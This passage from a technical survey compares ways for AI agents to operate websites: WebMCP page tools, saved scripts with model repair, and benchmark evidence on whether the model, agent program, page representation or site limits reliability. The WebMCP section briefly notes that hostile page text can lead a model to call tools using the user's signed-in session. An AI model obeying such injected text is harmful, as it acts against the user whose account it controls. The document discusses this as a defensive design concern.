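WebMCP is a proposed way for a web page to offer such functions to an agent that already has the page open. Playwright MCP is a different thing, since it offers a model general browser actions that work on any site. With WebMCP, the shop's developer writes a tool for the shop. In the form that Google Chrome Labs' *WebMCP* demonstration uses, the chair page might contain:

```js
await document.modelContext.registerTool({
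  name: "filter_chairs",
  description: "Filter and sort the office chairs on this page.",
  inputSchema: {
    type: "object",
    properties: {
      max_price: { type: "number" },
      sort_by: { type: "string", enum: ["Relevance", "Rating"] }
    },
    required: ["max_price", "sort_by"]
  },
  execute: async (input) => {
    return await showChairs(input.max_price, input.sort_by);
  }
});
```

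The browser passes the tool's name, description and list of inputs to the agent. The model never has to locate the price field. It replies with a call:

```json
{"tool": "filter_chairs",
 "arguments": {"max_price": 200, "sort_by": "Rating"}}
```

The browser runs `showChairs` in the page, and the agent receives what it returns, such as the names and prices of the matching chairs. If the page's own filter uses the same function, the shop can move the price field or add an "Apply" button without affecting the agent. Developers can also turn an existing HTML form into a tool by adding attributes to it.

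WebMCP tools run with the page's access and the user's signed-in session, according to Microsoft's *Expose site actions to AI agents with WebMCP* (2026). Each tool belongs to one page, so a basket page, for example, has to register its own. An agent can't find a page's tools until it has opened the page, and it can still click the ordinary controls where no tool exists.

Access to the user's session is also risky because hostile text on a page can cause a model to call a tool. A developer can mark a tool as read-only or label its output as untrusted. Nabors (2026), in *Google and OpenAI Want Your Site to Talk to Agents*, notes that the draft also names a method for asking the user's permission during a call but doesn't yet define how it works.

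WebMCP is still experimental in late 2026. Google's Chrome team released an early preview on 10 February, according to notes by a W3C Community Group. Chrome has since run an origin trial, which lets registered live sites use an unfinished feature for a limited time. Nabors reported in September that this trial would last through Chrome 156 and that ChatGPT's built-in browser also supported WebMCP. Microsoft also offers an origin trial, starting with Edge 159.

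The specification has editors from Microsoft and Google, but it is a draft report by the Web Machine Learning Community Group. It is not a W3C standard or on the track to become one, and its details have kept changing. For example, the February preview used `navigator.modelContext`, and the current version uses `document.modelContext`.

Chrome for Developers' *WebMCP* guide claims higher accuracy than clicking but gives no measurements. Lou and colleagues describe WebMCP but left it out of their experiments. The closest evidence comes from Steiner and colleagues, although their functions ran on the shops' servers, not in the page. *webMCP* (2025) describes a separate scheme with nearly the same name, so its results are weak evidence about the browser proposal. It reports 78.6 percent fewer tokens on shopping pages and slightly lower answer quality (97.9 percent compared with 98.8).

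### Upkeep, and shops that would rather not help

The same scheme's estimate for describing a site to agents is 15 to 30 minutes for a simple form and 8 to 16 hours for a complete checkout. The browser proposal would need similar kinds of work, and somebody has to maintain the result. If the chair shop adds a filter for delivery time but nobody updates `filter_chairs`, the new filter won't be available to agents that rely on the tool. Chrome for Developers' *A developer toolkit to make your website agent-ready* (2026) describes automatic checks for missing tools and invalid input definitions. These checks can't verify that a valid tool still works as described.

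Some shops have reasons to keep agents on the ordinary page or off the site. Nabors points out that retailers earn money from advertisements and from suggesting additional purchases, which an agent may ignore. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over customers who shopped on Amazon through Perplexity's Comet browser. Amazon won an order that kept Comet off its site, then lost it on appeal in August 2026, and the case continues. Shopify, whose customers are merchants, instead encourages shopping by agents.

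A cooperating shop also decides what its tools return. The chair shop could place a sponsored chair first in the results of `filter_chairs`, or offer no way to sort by price. Procedures that the agent learns for itself don't need the shop's consent, which is their main advantage over WebMCP. They also work on the many sites whose owners have never heard of WebMCP.

### A script that calls a model when it breaks

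If a company orders chairs every week, a model can write a script for the order once, and the browser driver can run it each week without the model working out the clicks again. When a step fails, the model repairs it and the script continues.

*ActionEngine* (Zhong, Faisal and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest measured evidence for this approach. The system first explores a site and records the types of page, the operations available on each, and where those operations lead. For a new task, a model reads the relevant part of this map and writes a complete program. Ordinary code fills in missing navigation steps, and Playwright runs the program. If a step fails, an agent completes it by looking at the page, then corrects the map for later tasks. The program can also call a model to make judgements, such as whether a review is positive.

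ActionEngine completed 91.2 percent of 655 WebArena tasks, compared with 82.7 percent for Claude Code working step by step with the same model. ActionEngine was 3.2 times faster and cost an eighth as much per task. The 655 tasks match the total for WebArena's shopping, shop administration, GitLab and forum sites, so the score isn't comparable with results that include its maps and multi-site tasks. Tasks with unpredictable search results remained difficult to plan in advance, and the step-by-step approach often helped with those.

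Exploring a site costs money before the first task. If exploration costs $C$, a step-by-step agent costs $c_a$ per task and the program costs $c_p$, the exploration has paid for itself after

$$n = \frac{C}{c_a - c_p}$$

tasks. On the tested sites, this took between 39 and 101 tasks. It would never be worth it for a customer who wants one chair, and a redesign that forces a complete new exploration starts the count again. WebArena's sites stay the same, so the experiment mainly tests repairs to an incomplete map. It doesn't show how often a live site would need them.

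*Agentic Compilation* (Chundru, 2026) argues that saved procedures cost less than using a model at every step. Chundru works for Selfotix, which sells browser automation. In the paper's design, a model reads a shortened page once and writes the whole procedure as a JSON file. A person reviews the file, and a program runs it without the model. For collecting data from 500 business profiles, Chundru estimates a cost of $150 for an agent that reads the full page at every step, $15 with heavy caching, and under $0.10 for the saved procedure. Chundru calculated these costs rather than measuring them in a side-by-side test.

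The model produced a usable file in 46 of 50 attempts at collecting data, 47 of 50 at identifying a site's technology, and 8 of 10 at filling in complicated forms. The usable files gave correct results 95 to 98 percent of the time. Chundru's design calls the model again when a selector matches nothing, a pop-up or delay interrupts the script, or the collected data has the wrong form, but the paper reports no test of these repairs.

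Repairs would probably be cheap. The agent costs an estimated 30 cents per profile, and writing a procedure with the most expensive model in the comparison cost about 9 cents. If one run in ten needed a repair at that price, repairs would add less than a cent per run.

A larger difficulty is that some breakages don't produce an error. When the chair shop puts a sponsored chair at the top of the list, the script adds that chair to the basket without an error, because the button works and the basket holds one item in the expected form. The script can catch this without a model by comparing the chair's rating with those of all the listed chairs, but its author has to include that check before the shop makes the change.

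## Which part limits reliability most

A part of a browser agent is the bottleneck to the extent that improving it alone, with everything else unchanged, raises the success rate. If $S$ is the success rate, $x$ the current part, $x'$ a better version of it and $c$ everything else, the gain is

$$\Delta = S(x', c) - S(x, c)$$

The gain depends on $c$ as well as on the part itself. For example, an agent that has planned to buy the wrong chair gains little from picking the right button more often. By this test, no single part is the main limit for browser agents in general, because a change that helps one agent a great deal can do nothing for another, or make it worse.

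### Why counting failures doesn't settle it

Most failure analyses consist of reading the logs and labeling what went wrong. Suppose an agent attempts 100 chair orders and fails 70 of them. A cookie banner blocks it in 50 of the failed runs, and it forgets to sort in 40, so 20 runs have both faults. Removing the banner would fix 30 runs, although 50 have that label. Making the agent remember to sort would fix 20. Doing both would fix all 70, which is 20 more than the sum of the separate gains.

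Repairs can also overlap. If an agent program that closes banners and a model that recognises them would each fix the same 30 failed runs, using both would still fix only those 30.

Error labels also appear in successful runs. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to search 1,634 logs for several kinds of behaviour. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, 97.7 percent of failed runs contained a tool error, as did every run that solved any part of its problem.

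On AssistantBench, where agents look things up on the web, the model flagged an "environmental barrier", such as a browser crash, in 56.4 percent of failed runs and 2.3 percent of successful ones. Much of this difference comes from the rule for the label, which flags a run when the agent gives no final answer and neither the step limit nor repeated failed navigation explains why. A run without an answer can hardly succeed, so the difference is weaker evidence that the tooling is to blame than it appears.

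Statistical controls help only partly. After adjusting for benchmark, model and task, Kapoor and colleagues found that runs in which the agent verified its result had 1.87 times the odds of success. They present this as causal inference, but an agent that has found an answer also has more to verify. They acknowledge elsewhere that they can't tell whether fixing a labelled error would complete the task or only expose the next error. To find out, they would have had to save the state of the agent and its environment at each failure, correct the error and continue from there, but they lacked the resources to do this.

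### Four candidates

Researchers have blamed the model's planning and adaptation, its grounding, the agent program and page representation, and the site. Each has been the subject of at least one experiment that improved it and left most of the rest alone:

| Part | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Human-written plans replaced GPT-5-nano's own | Small gain, to 36.4% of tasks |
| Adaptation | StressWeb's pages told the agent to double-click | 26.2% → 31.3% of checkpoints |
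| Grounding | People picked the element that SeeAct's model had described | 37.8% → 51.1% of tasks |
| Agent program | Han revised WebFovea three times, with the same model | 31% → 57% of tasks |
| Page representation | GPT-5.1 (high) read HTML instead of the accessibility tree | 55.8% → 73.3% of tasks |
| Site | GPT-5 could call functions that people had written for WebArena's sites | 36.5% → 49.9% of tasks |

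These gains can't be used to rank the parts, because the tasks, the models and the size of the improvement differ. People pick a described element almost perfectly, while HTML is only another available way of presenting the page.

The argument that planning and adaptation are the main limits on reliability relies largely on comparisons with people, such as those in StressWeb. However, putting a person in the agent's place replaces the model, the agent program and the page representation all at once.

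SeeAct is the cleanest test of grounding because people changed only the model's choice of element. But its model dates from 2024, and current models probably have less trouble with grounding on ordinary buttons than on sliders and drag-and-drop lists.

The evidence that the agent program and page representation limit reliability comes from tests with newer and stronger models. WebFovea gained partly by finishing more tasks before time ran out, but that does not explain the gain from HTML.

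The evidence about sites is harder to interpret. The functions partly made up for a weak browsing agent. BreakingWeb made its sites worse and agents' scores fell, which shows that agents depend on the site but not how many failures improving ordinary sites would prevent. The same caution applies to most of StressWeb.

### Selenium against Playwright

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the browser driver. No published study appears to swap Selenium for Playwright while keeping the model, agent program, page representation and tasks the same. *NaviQAte* (2024) uses Selenium to run its agent and Playwright to replay the recorded actions and produce visual traces, but it doesn't compare the drivers. In the tests with delayed scripts, the performance of the two Playwright agents declined sooner than that of the Selenium agent, but the agents and websites also differed.

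A fair test would require more than swapping one library for the other, because Selenium returns an error immediately when something covers a button, while Playwright keeps trying to click it. The experimenter would have to either treat Playwright's retrying as part of the driver or make the agent program retry after Selenium's error, which would remove much of the difference.

The evidence that the driver is seldom the bottleneck is indirect. Many of the tooling faults that researchers have found and fixed, such as WebFovea's scaling error, were in the agent program, so the tooling can be at fault even when Selenium or Playwright has worked correctly.

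### Ten model settings under two agent programs

Published scores rarely separate the model's effect from the agent program's. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) points out that most WebArena reports describe complete systems, which can differ in their prompts, actions, retry rules and much else.

The study by Kapoor and colleagues is more useful because it runs the same models under different programs. It covers nine models and nine benchmarks, with 21,730 runs at a total cost of about $40,000. On Online-Mind2Web, the researchers used two agent programs, SeeAct and Browser Use. They replaced Claude Opus 4.1 with Sonnet 4 on this benchmark because they expected Opus to cost about $20,000. Ten model settings have a success rate under both programs, in percent:

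| Model (reasoning effort) | SeeAct | Browser Use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (medium) | 42.3 | 32.0 |
| o3 (medium) | 39.0 | 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (high) | 36.7 | 39.3 |
| o4-mini (high) | 32.0 | 20.0 |
| o4-mini (low) | 31.7 | 18.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.3 | 36.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (high) | 30.3 | 39.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.3 | 38.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26.7 | 29.0 |

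In these results, changing the program mattered about as much as changing the model. Two model settings under the same program differ by 7.6 points on average, and the same setting differs by 7.9 points on average between SeeAct and Browser Use. The gap between the best and worst settings is larger, at about 16 points under SeeAct and 22 under Browser Use, while the largest gap between the programs for any one setting is 13 points. But ten settings will naturally spread further than two programs, so comparing two at a time is fairer.

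SeeAct and Browser Use performed about equally well overall, averaging 33.4 and 32.2 percent across the ten settings. Kapoor and colleagues say that Claude models do better with Browser Use and OpenAI models with SeeAct, but in their table GPT-4.1 scored six points higher with Browser Use. Each combination ran only once on 300 live tasks, so gaps of less than about eight points could be chance, but six of the ten gaps are larger.

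For the three models in the table that were tested at two reasoning settings, higher effort changed the score by between −0.7 and +2.0 points, which is well within chance. The "high" setting allowed Claude only 4,096 reasoning tokens, so the increase was modest. In experiments by Enomoto and colleagues, a larger thinking budget did help GPT-5.1, especially with HTML. More reasoning seems to help most when the page representation contains enough information for the model to reason about.

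Of the 300 tasks, 265 were recorded as solved by at least one of the 22 agents, while the best single agent solved 127. The sites may have made more than the remaining 35 tasks impossible, because the judge could have mistaken some failures for successes. If it wrongly accepted just 5 percent of failures, independently each time, an impossible task would still have a 68 percent chance of at least one recorded success in 22 attempts.

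Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, reanalysed the leaderboard's data to test whether different programs rank models in the same order. Their measure is 1 when the rankings agree completely and close to 0 when one program's ranking is almost no help in predicting the other's. Of the nine benchmarks, Online-Mind2Web had the lowest value, 0.151, and CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce scientific results, had the highest, 0.852. The estimate for Online-Mind2Web is very uncertain, with a plausible range from 0.004 to 0.577, because it is based on only two programs. However, the table above also suggests little agreement, since the rank correlation between its two columns is only about 0.04 across the ten settings.

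Hardy and colleagues estimate that adding an unlimited number of similar tasks to Online-Mind2Web would raise the reliability of its model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153. Testing the models under more agent programs would help more. The benchmark ranks complete agents much more reliably, so someone choosing between finished products can still use it.

All of these models came out between February and August 2025, and Princeton HAL has paused adding new ones, so the table describes agents from mid-2025.

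### When the model and page representation change together

The WorkArena results show why it makes no sense to assign a fixed share of failures to the model. GPT-5.1 (high) leads gpt-oss-20b (high) by 9.4 points when both read the accessibility tree and by 45.7 when both read HTML:

| | Tree | HTML | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b (high) | 46.4 | 27.6 | −18.8 |
| GPT-5.1 (high) | 55.8 | 73.3 | +17.5 |
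| GPT-5.1's lead | 9.4 | 45.7 | +36.3 |

If a team replaces gpt-oss-20b reading the tree with GPT-5.1 reading HTML, its agent's success rate rises by 26.9 points, whether it changes the model or the page representation first. If it changes the model first, the new model adds 9.4 points, or 35 percent of the improvement, and HTML adds the other 17.5. If it changes the representation first, HTML lowers the success rate by 18.8 points, and the new model then raises it by 45.7, or 170 percent of the final improvement.

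The number in the bottom right corner is the interaction, which is the amount by which one change alters the effect of the other:

$$73.3 - 55.8 - 27.6 + 46.4 = 36.3$$

If the two parts contributed independently, this would be close to zero. With 330 tasks in each cell, chance could plausibly account for about 10 points of it.

Even after averaging over the two orders, neither part has a fixed share, because the effect of the page representation depends on the model. A team using GPT-5.1 with the tree could gain 17.5 points by switching to HTML, while a team using gpt-oss-20b with HTML could gain 18.8 by switching to the tree. These opposite effects nearly cancel in the average, which is 27.6 points for the model and −0.7 for HTML. The page representation therefore appears hardly to matter, although it is a serious bottleneck for both teams.

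### 126 agent programs with newer models

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Tax for GUI Agents*, tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, under 126 configurations of an agent program. They varied the form of the actions, the format of the reply, the history and screenshots that the model received, and the image resolution. The 55 tasks come from OSWorld and involve ten kinds of work, only one of which is using Chrome, so the results apply to computer use in general. These are the average, lowest and highest scores across the configurations for four of the models:

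| Model | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.3 | 58.0 | 94.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 75.6 | 14.3 | 94.1 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 72.9 | 9.1 | 92.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 58.3 | 3.8 | 95.9 |

GPT-6 Astra's scores depended least on the configuration, but Claude Fable 5's still varied widely, so a strong model doesn't necessarily work well with every agent program. In their best configurations, six of the eight models scored between 88.9 and 95.9. The highest of 126 scores is always partly due to luck, but for these six models the choice of configuration apparently mattered more than the choice of model.

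Changing the action tools and the coordinate scale, with the rest of the configuration the same, reversed the ranking of two models. With separate functions for clicking, dragging and typing, and coordinates in pixels, Kimi K3 scored 87.7 and Qwen3.8 Flash Next scored 28.9. With a single tool for all actions, and coordinates on a scale from 0 to 999, Kimi K3 scored 32.7 and Qwen scored 81.6.

A strict rule about reply format accounts for part of such gaps. If a reply was invalid, the program resent the same request without an error message, and after three invalid replies the task scored zero. This ended 34 percent of Kimi K3's runs, more than half of them at the first action. Qwen failed to insert a sound file into a presentation because it wrote its coordinates as `x=[780]` where the function required a plain number.

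Zhao and colleagues then repeated Qwen's runs with an error message after each invalid reply. This comes close to the ideal experiment of correcting one error and seeing what happens next. When Qwen's first attempt at an action was invalid, it produced a valid one within three attempts 98.7 percent of the time. Of the runs with at least one such correction, 54 percent earned full credit and 38 percent still scored zero, so fixing the format was often enough but frequently exposed another problem. Playwright's tools already return an error for an outdated element reference, so browser agents that use them may depend less on the configuration than these figures suggest.

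Some changes to the agent program hurt every model. With one screenshot, replacing the full history with short notes on past actions lowered average scores by 7 to 24 points (11 for GPT-6 Astra). An agent program can therefore be bad for models in general, not just a poor match for one.

Two other late-2026 papers vary both the model and the agent software on web tasks. *A Baseline Assessment for the Agentic Web Technology Stack* (2026) combines three models, four frameworks and three protocols on 300 Mind2Web tasks, for 10,800 runs. This design is suitable for finding interactions, but it limits each run to three steps, fewer than the chair order takes. *Grow the Harness, Not the Context* (2026) compares agent programs with three open models on WebArena Verified, three times each. Its final test has only 50 tasks, so it can reliably detect only large differences.

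Coding agents' success depends much less on the program around the model. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) compares three models under three agent programs on 642 coding tasks. The task explains 32 percent of the variance in whether a run succeeds, the model 2.7 percent and the program 0.3 percent. Kimi K3's score varied by 55 points between programs in the desktop test, but the only significant difference between its coding programs was 1.7 points. A likely reason is that coding programs all give the model much the same text files and commands, while programs for operating a screen differ in what they show the model and how they translate its actions. Kimi K3 did, however, use twice as many tokens per solved coding task under one program as under another.

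### A synthesis of 27 papers

Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, combine 27 papers on failures of language-model agents, covering 19 benchmarks, of which web browsing is only one subject. They sort the failures into six groups:

- wrong tool calls and wrong values in them
- plans that break the task's constraints
- decline over long tasks as the history grows
- poor coordination between agents
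- unsafe behaviour
- faulty measurement

They also conclude that failures compound nonlinearly as tasks get longer, and that a more elaborate agent program, or scaffold, doesn't consistently improve reliability.

The groups are a useful list of things to check, but like other failure labels, they don't show which repair would work best. An invalid coordinate counts as a wrong tool call whether the best repair is a better model, a different action format or an error message.

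The conclusion about scaffolding is right if "additional" means adding more components. WALT's generated tools didn't help GPT-5, and WebFovea's notes about unchanged pages didn't stop its model from repeating itself. But the agent program still matters. WebFovea's better repairs mostly made existing actions work, and the reversal between Kimi K3 and Qwen came from changing the form of the actions, without adding a layer of control. The faster decline on longer tasks doesn't prove that models reason worse as they go, because a constant error rate per step would also make long tasks fail more often.

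### The argument that the DOM is the weakness

InfoQ's *The AI Productivity Paradox in Test Automation* traces the problem to the DOM. The article is about testing websites, but its argument would apply to browser agents too. Playwright and similar tools check an element's state in the DOM, while users respond to what they see and care about the result. A page can show a "Submit" button before its script has made the button work, so if a program clicks too soon, nothing happens. A program can also change a quantity from 1 to 5 and have the page's script reset it within 50 milliseconds, so the order goes through with the old number. On this view, using AI to generate tests from page code just produces fragile tests faster.

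The article supports this with experience from the field. For example, one team's test suite took eight minutes instead of five after the team raised its time limits to deal with unreliable tests. The article includes no experiment that compares control through the DOM with control through vision.

Reading the DOM doesn't cause these timing faults. A button that doesn't work yet can look ready in a screenshot too, so an agent that relies on vision would also click too soon. According to the article, a program may also click whatever is covering a button and report success, but Playwright's checks before a click normally prevent this.

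The evidence also doesn't support replacing the DOM with images. GPT-5.1 did better on WorkArena when it received more of the page's code. In the Online-Mind2Web comparison, SeeAct, which uses screenshots, led Browser Use by only about one point on average, with large differences in both directions for individual models. In *TimeWarp*, Qwen3-VL did worse with marked screenshots than with the accessibility tree on all six site designs. The case for screenshots is stronger for visual work. Adding them to the tree greatly helped Claude Opus 4.7 with documents, spreadsheets and slides.

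The article's solution still uses the DOM for routine steps. The program waits until the layout is stable, the button's event handler is attached and the browser is idle, then tries an ordinary click. It requests coordinates from a vision model only if that click fails. However, the sample code checks for the handler with a command that exists only in Chrome's developer tools. In an ordinary page, the code would never find the handler, so it would wait until the time limit and call the slow vision model every time.

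InfoQ's most useful proposal is to check the result of an action instead of assuming the click worked, which would help an agent regardless of how it reads the page. In BreakingWeb, agents often stopped at a false "Saved" message. However, InfoQ's sample code for this check inspects the data the browser sent instead of the server's reply, so it can't show whether the shop accepted the order.
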